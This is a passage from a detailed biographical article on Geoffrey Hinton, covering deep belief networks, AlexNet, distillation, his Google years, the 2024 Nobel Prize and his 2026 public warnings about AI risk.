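|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 1.25% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| Best ordinary backpropagation network | 1.5% |
| Nearest neighbour (copy the label of the most similar training image) | 2.8% |

The 2006 network misclassified 15 fewer digits in 10,000 than the support vector machine. None of these methods used information about which pixels are next to each other. Networks that did, and that were also trained on artificially distorted images, had already reached an error rate of 0.4% in 2003, so the 2006 network did not set an overall record. It did show that a network with three hidden layers could be trained well and could beat the support vector machine under the same conditions.

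In the same year Hinton and his student Ruslan Salakhutdinov published a simpler method in *Science*. They trained the layers one at a time, as before, and then fine-tuned the network with ordinary backpropagation, which reduced the digit error to 1.2%. The first step, called pretraining, sets the weights so that backpropagation starts with useful features.

Researchers later found that they could skip pretraining one layer at a time for most tasks, though it still helped when labelled data were scarce. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues, in Schmidhuber's group, reached an error rate of 0.35% on MNIST with plain backpropagation, a fast graphics processor and many distorted digits. Better starting weights and a different type of unit kept the error signal from fading. In today's language models, "pretraining" means training the whole network at once, by backpropagation, to predict text.

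### The CIFAR programme and the students

Hinton's first CIFAR fellowship, in a programme on AI, robotics and society, ended in 1998. In 2004 he, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded the institute to fund a new programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton directed. Its purpose was to work out how the brain learns to interpret what it sees and to build machines that learn in similar ways, according to Sandusky (2024) in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*. Early members included LeCun, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung, Max Welling and several of Hinton's former students.

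Sandusky writes that Hinton led the programme for ten years, while according to Hinton's University of Toronto biography he was director until 2013. His CV lists his second CIFAR fellowship as 2004 to 2014. He may have given up the directorship a year before the fellowship ended, which would reconcile the dates.

The programme gave researchers who were a minority in their own departments a regular group to work with and a way to bring in younger people. Its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants, and the school has since had more than 2,700 alumni. These figures come from CIFAR, which has an interest in the programme's reputation. Nobody can say how the field would have developed without the programme, but Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award, were all in it during the years before deep learning became popular.

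Ilya Sutskever, who joined Hinton's laboratory in the early 2000s, told Onstad that its ten or so students felt like outsiders with "a rare insight". Jobs and research money in AI were scarce, and companies seldom made offers. Few good universities did this kind of research, so the students who believed in it came to Hinton, and he could choose among them. His former students remember him working alongside them instead of handing out tasks.

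Hinton's doctoral students included Radford Neal, Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey, Teh, Salakhutdinov, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky. When companies began to look for people who could train neural networks, many of the people available had studied or worked in Toronto. By 2018 dozens of his former students held prominent positions at Google, Facebook, Apple and Uber or in universities.

### Speech

In 2009 two more of Hinton's students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, applied deep belief networks to speech. They used one to replace the acoustic model, the part of a speech recogniser that estimates which speech sound a short stretch of audio belongs to. On TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded sentences, their network had an error rate of 23.0% in identifying speech sounds, against 24.4% for the best comparable earlier system.

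Hinton calls this "only slightly better", but a pair of students had used a general-purpose method to beat technology that engineers had been refining for decades. Speech also suited neural networks because the American military's research agency had paid for large shared datasets, which gave researchers millions of examples. IBM, Microsoft and Google switched to neural networks for acoustic modelling, and their researchers published a joint paper with the Toronto group in 2012. In that paper, a network with six hidden layers had an error rate on TIMIT of 22.4% with pretraining and 23.4% without it. Google put the technology into Android phones the same year, and Hinton recalls that they caught up with Apple's Siri.

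Through the speech work, Hinton also learned the value of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once and that gamers bought for graphics. A former student from Carnegie Mellon had recommended them to him in about 2006. In a 2009 lecture to about a thousand researchers, he told them to buy Nvidia's GPUs, which would run their programs some thirty times faster. He then asked Nvidia for a free one, but the company declined.

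### AlexNet

ImageNet, a project led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had collected more than 14 million photographs and had people sort them into about 20,000 categories. Its annual competition used 1,000 of these categories, with about 1.2 million training images. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

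Hinton told Mitchell who did what for the 2012 entry, now known as AlexNet. Sutskever realised that a neural network trained with backpropagation could win, and wanted Krizhevsky to build it. Hinton was not keen at first. Krizhevsky had already been working on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images named after the institute, so Sutskever prepared the ImageNet data to make it easy for him to switch. Sutskever also helped design the network. Krizhevsky wrote the code, which Hinton believes was much better than anyone else's, and ran it on two Nvidia GPUs in his bedroom. Hinton paid for the GPUs and contributed several ideas. He also said that LeCun had seen the same opportunity but could not get anyone in his laboratory to pursue it.

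The network had about 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable weights, arranged in eight layers. The first five layers were convolutional, a design that LeCun had developed for reading digits. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so it can detect the same feature anywhere. Each unit in the last three layers took input from every unit in the layer before. Training took five to six days, with the network split between the two GPUs because it did not fit in the memory of one.

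Hinton suggested using rectified linear units, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. An active unit's output rises at the same rate as its input, so the unit multiplies the error signal by 1. Units in older networks had weakened the signal by multiplying it by at most a quarter. Hinton also suggested training on large patches taken from different positions in each image, which gave the network many slightly shifted versions of every photograph.

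His third suggestion, dropout, was a new way to reduce overfitting, which was a serious risk with 60 million weights and 1.2 million images. Each time the network processes a training image, dropout switches off a random half of the units in a layer. A unit then cannot depend on particular other units to correct its mistakes, so it has to learn something useful on its own. After training, all the units are on, and their outputs are halved because about twice as many are active. The effect resembles averaging the answers of a huge number of different networks that share their weights. AlexNet used dropout in two of its last three layers, and Hinton remembers that it reduced the error by about one percentage point.

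AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Hinton told Mitchell that the figure was 15 or 16% "depending on how you count it". The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger part of ImageNet. Averaging the predictions of five networks without that extra training gave an error of 16.4%, and a single network had an error of about 18%, still far below the runner-up's.

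In 2011 Cireşan and colleagues had already won a traffic-sign recognition contest with convolutional networks on GPUs. But critics could dismiss digits and traffic signs as narrow problems, and the lead on MNIST in 2006 had been tiny. ImageNet consisted of ordinary photographs from the web, which vision researchers had said neural networks would never handle. Those researchers' own methods had levelled off at an error of about 25%, and AlexNet cut that by more than a third on a test that its makers had not designed. The large companies had also just seen neural networks succeed at speech recognition, and a second success in such a different area suggested to them that the method would work for perception in general.

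Two of the strongest opponents, Jitendra Malik and Andrew Zisserman, looked at the results and conceded that Hinton had been right, which Hinton says "never happens in science". Zisserman then took up neural networks, and Hinton reckons that within about a year Zisserman's group in Oxford was building better ones than Toronto's.

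## Google, the Vector Institute and the Nobel Prize, 2012 to 2026

After AlexNet, large companies began offering to hire Hinton, with or without Krizhevsky and Sutskever, or to fund a company of theirs. None of the three knew what their work was worth. Hinton told Mitchell that Craig Boutilier, a Toronto colleague and an expert on auctions, advised him to hold one. So in 2012 the three set up DNNresearch, a company with no other staff and no product that existed only so a buyer could hire them.

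The auction took place that December in a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe, during the field's annual conference. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu, and DeepMind, then a London start-up. DeepMind dropped out early. Each new bid had to raise the price by a million dollars.

The three stopped the bidding themselves at $44 million, a price Fortune (2024) also gives. They couldn't imagine what more money would be good for, and had begun to care more about whom they would work for. Hinton could not fly at the time, which counted against Baidu. He had also spent the summer of 2012 at Google, working under the engineer Jeff Dean. *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation* (Jacobs, 2025) calls him a "64-year-old intern". The three told Baidu that they had received an offer they couldn't refuse, by which Hinton meant the chance to work with Dean. Because they ended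 the auction early, the company might have sold for more.

Google's research director, Peter Norvig, said that Google had attracted Hinton by asking whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's", according to MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact*.

The University of Toronto announced the sale on 12 March 2013 in *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*. Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google. Hinton divided his time between the university and Google, working in the company's Toronto office and spending several months a year at its California headquarters. The deal also supported his remaining graduate students, who kept their academic freedom. Google had recently given his group $600,000.

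### Half-time at Google

Hinton's CV lists two half-time posts at Google. He was a Distinguished Researcher from March 2013 to September 2016, then a Vice President and Engineering Fellow until 2023. He became an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto in January 2014, at 66. Some sources wrongly date the emeritus title to 2023, the year he left Google.

Within about a year of the sale, Sutskever and colleagues at Google, and Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, had built neural networks that translated between languages. Hinton calls this the final nail in the coffin of symbolic AI. Translation turns one string of symbols into another, so it should have been the task best suited to rules for manipulating symbols.

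Hinton used Google's computers to return to some of his old ideas. In a 2016 paper he revisited fast-changing weights, an idea from his first talk at Edinburgh. In 2017 he, Dean and others revived the mixture of experts, which dated from 1991. They built layers containing thousands of small networks, only a few of which ran for each input, so a model could have far more weights without a proportional increase in computation. Many of today's large language models use this design.

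### Distillation

The most accurate system is often a very large network, or an average of several, and is too slow or expensive to run for millions of users. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Dean trained a small network to imitate a large one. They acknowledged that Rich Caruana and colleagues had done something similar in 2006, and added a way to control how much of the large network's knowledge passes to the small one.

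A classifier produces one number, z, for each possible answer, and a formula called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is a temperature, as in the Boltzmann machine, and normally equals 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. The paper's example is a photograph of a BMW. A good network will rarely mistake it for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely still to mistake it for a carrot. Suppose the large network's outputs for the three answers are 5, 2 and 0:

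| Answer | Output | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 5 | 0.947 | 0.522 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0.047 | 0.286 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.006 | 0.192 |

An ordinary label gives the small network only the correct answer, "BMW". The large network's probabilities also show that a BMW is more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, but at T = 1 this information has almost no effect on training. Training adjusts each output of the small network in proportion to the gap between its probability and the large network's. If the small network starts with a probability of 0.333 for each answer, the gap at T = 1 is 0.286 for the truck and 0.327 for the carrot, so training pushes both down almost equally. At T = 5 the gaps are 0.047 and 0.141, so training pushes the carrot down three times as hard as the truck.

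Raising T also shrinks the changes to the weights, roughly in proportion to 1/T². When the small network learns from ordinary labels as well, the method therefore multiplies the imitation part of the loss by T², which is 25 at T = 5. After training, the small network runs at T = 1.

On the MNIST digits, a large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller one made 146 errors with ordinary training and 74 when it learned from the large network at T = 20. In another test, the small network's training images included no 3s. After the researchers corrected a single number, the network's overall bias for the answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for other digits.

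Distillation also worked on a realistic speech task. One network identified 58.9% of the short slices of sound correctly, and an average of ten networks identified 61.1%. A single network trained to imitate the ten reached 60.8%, keeping most of the gain while needing a tenth of the computation to run. Distillation is now a standard way to make small language models from large ones.

Two of Hinton's other ideas from these years have had much less influence. Capsules, which he developed mainly from 2017, are groups of units that represent a part of an object together with its position and orientation. They did well on small images but never displaced convolutional networks or the transformers that followed. The Forward-Forward algorithm of 2022 replaces the backward pass of backpropagation with a second forward pass, on false data, and lets each layer adjust its own weights. Researchers still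 study it for low-power hardware, but nobody trains leading models with it.

### The Vector Institute

Hinton says his own department in Toronto was one of the last to accept that neural networks worked. He told Mitchell that in about 2012 he tried to get a computer science post there for his former student Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who had an offer from Harvard. The department's AI group replied that it already had its quota of neural-network people and was short of specialists in knowledge representation. Salakhutdinov took a job in statistics instead, and Carnegie Mellon later hired him away.

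The Vector Institute, an independent non-profit organisation in Toronto, was created partly so that fewer researchers would leave for the United States. Its founders announced it in March 2017, with backing from the Ontario and federal governments and some thirty companies. It was meant to do research on deep learning, train many more graduates in it and help Canadian companies and hospitals use it. Richard Zemel, another of Hinton's former students, was its first research director. Hinton's CV lists him as chief scientific adviser from January 2017 and marks the role "pro bono". The institute still describes his aim as finding an efficient learning procedure and showing that "this is how the brain learns to see".

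### The Turing Award

On 27 March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery gave Hinton, Bengio and LeCun the Turing Award for 2018, so sources differ on the year. The three shared $1 million. For Hinton, the association cited the backpropagation paper, the Boltzmann machine and AlexNet. Schmidhuber, who was already disputing the credit for backpropagation, also objected to this award.

### Leaving Google

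Hinton left Google at the end of April 2023, aged 75. Most press accounts say he left to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Fortune wrote that he retired to free himself from corporate ties, and Fourlis (2026) repeated the explanation in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, the presenter begins a sentence about why Hinton left, and a recording of Hinton finishes it with "Blow the whistle". This doesn't establish his motive, because the presenter supplies the link between leaving and whistle-blowing.

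In June 2024 Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that he had left Google "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn people.

However, Hinton's own words at the time supported the press's version. On 1 May 2023, the day the news broke, he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. That statement deserves more weight than a remark made a year later, but both may be true, since a man of 75 may be ready to retire and also see that retiring would let him speak more freely. He had already warned about AI in a CBS television interview that March, according to his CV, but he told Mitchell that he hadn't talked much about the risks until he left.

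By then he had changed his mind about how close the danger was. In 1998 he had thought very intelligent machines were hundreds of years away. Early in 2023 he concluded that digital networks are a better form of intelligence than brains, because they can share what they learn. Copies of one network can each train on different data and calculate how the weights should change. If all the copies then apply the combined changes, each benefits from the others' training. Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion weights can share about a trillion bits at a time this way, while a spoken sentence carries perhaps a hundred.

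That is a ratio of ten billion to one, although it compares the size of the messages, not the useful knowledge in them. The argument is a good reason to expect such systems to know far more than any person. Showing that they would try to take control requires a further argument about their goals.

### The Nobel Prize

Hinton was in a hotel room in California in October 2024 when he got the call from Stockholm about the Nobel Prize in Physics. In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he recalls that his first reaction was "I don't do physics" and that he suspected a prank. For a couple of days he thought he might be dreaming, since he put a psychologist's chance of winning the physics prize at one in two million, but his chance of winning it in his own dream at one in two.

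Hinton and John Hopfield each received half of the Nobel Prize in Physics "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning ...". Hopfield received his half for his 1982 memory network. The Nobel Prize website attributes Hinton's half to the Boltzmann machine of 1983 to 1985, which he created with tools from statistical physics, and does not mention backpropagation.

Many physicists and computer scientists shared Hinton's first reaction. The Nobel committee replied that the laureates had used physics to build their networks, and that physicists now use neural networks, for example to sift particle collisions in the search for the Higgs boson and to remove noise from gravitational-wave measurements.

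The first reply works well for Hopfield, a physicist who treated the units of his network like the atoms of a magnetic material. Other physicists then spent years working out how many memories such a network could hold. The reply is weaker for Hinton because, although the Boltzmann machine uses mathematics from physics, its "energy" is a score that its designers defined, and physicists learned nothing new about matter from it. The problem with the second reply is that physicists mostly use networks trained by backpropagation, whose successes are little evidence of the Boltzmann machine's value.

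The physics prize is also for inventions, and Jack Kilby received part of the 2000 prize for the integrated circuit. The question is then whether the Boltzmann machine did "enable" modern machine learning. In his Nobel lecture, Hinton compared restricted Boltzmann machines to an enzyme, because they helped researchers over a barrier by showing that deep networks could be trained, and were not needed afterwards. That fits the record, since the 2006 work on pretraining led to the speech recogniser of 2009, while AlexNet did not use pretraining. Hinton was describing a historical role, however, which is more modest than the one many readers will infer from the citation.

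Schmidhuber raised the other main objection, that the committee had passed over earlier inventors. In 1972, ten years before Hopfield, the Japanese researcher Shun-ichi Amari described a network that stores and completes patterns much as Hopfield's does. Hopfield added the energy function, which Hinton and Sejnowski needed for the Boltzmann machine. Choosing Hopfield was reasonable if the prize was for bringing physics into neural networks, but Amari had a stronger claim to have invented this kind of memory, and Willshaw's associative net was older still.

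Schmidhuber argued against Hinton by citing Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, who were training networks with several layers in Soviet Ukraine in 1965. Their work shows that the Boltzmann machine was not the first network with trainable hidden units. But Ivakhnenko and Lapa used a different method with no connection to statistical physics, so their work does not undermine the committee's narrower reason for the prize.

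Sejnowski's omission is the hardest to explain. He and Hinton worked equally on the Boltzmann machine, and Hinton says that neither would have had the theory without the other. Nobel rules allow three people to share a prize, and only two shared this one. Hinton has said that Sejnowski "could easily have been the third person", though he was not complaining.

Under the Nobel Foundation's statutes, the nominations and assessments stay closed for at least 50 years, so nobody outside the process can check how the committee weighed these names until at least October 2074.

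In the 1980s Hinton and Sejnowski were so sure that the brain works like a Boltzmann machine that they thought they might win the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. They agreed to split the money if only one of them won. After Hinton won the physics prize, he asked Sejnowski where to send Sejnowski's half. Sejnowski refused it because the award was also for later work that he had been less involved in. They compromised by using half of Hinton's share to set up a prize in Sejnowski's name for young researchers with "crazy theories of how the brain works".

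Hinton gave the other half to a Canadian organisation that trains people in Indigenous communities to produce safe drinking water. He had spent two months in Peru when he adopted a child there, and remembered how daily life revolved around finding water fit to drink.

In the same interview, on 6 December 2024, he said, "I wish I'd thought sooner about what was going to happen." He had always assumed that superintelligence was far off and that thinking about it could wait. He now saw an even chance of AI smarter than people within four to nineteen years. He said it was crazy to be sure either that all would be well or that AI would take over.

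### The emeritus years

In 2025 Hinton shared the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering with six others, including Hopfield, Bengio, LeCun and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Kalvapalle (2025) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* that he lectured that summer in the University of Toronto's Convocation Hall on whether AI could outmanoeuvre people and whether it has subjective experience. In June 2026 he told *Scientific American* that young scientists who are not American citizens should be very cautious about working in the United States. He said the country's strength in science had come largely from immigrants and that the Trump administration was undermining it.

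On 16 September 2026 Hinton addressed a private briefing for US senators of both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders had called it to discuss AI's "extraordinary dangers", according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The other speakers on the programme were the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Fourlis wrote that Hinton warned afterwards that there was perhaps a year left to set limits.

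In a podcast on 6 October, Hinton said he was a little more hopeful about politics after the briefing, but the senators who came were those already worried. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the conversation, reports that he wanted regulators to treat advanced AI like a new drug, requiring companies to prove it safe before release. He thought there were one or two years left to prepare. He did not expect development to stop, and thought AI too useful in science, medicine and teaching to refuse.

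Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that later that month Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, and answered an attack by Huang on his predictions. The two had previously been on better terms. Years after Nvidia declined to give Hinton a free GPU, he reminded Huang of it at a talk in Toronto, and Huang gave him one of the company's newest from his briefcase. Criticism of Hinton's forecasts is fair. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years, and he has since conceded that he spoke too broadly.

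Hinton was more pessimistic in November. In an interview with Booth (2026), *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that AI might cause a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems, and that people might turn out to have been better off without the technology. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, asked him whether AI could exterminate mankind. He saw "a significant chance of that" but said people could still do many things to prevent it. He wanted development slowed, and was not persuaded by Anthropic's argument that a careful company should continue in case China gets there first.

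Hinton, who turns 79 on 6 December 2026, still does research. In the October podcast he described discussing an algorithm he had thought of thirty years earlier with GPT, OpenAI's model. Within minutes it had designed an experiment, run the code and returned the results, work that would once have taken him a week. He still had to choose the problem and decide what the results meant.
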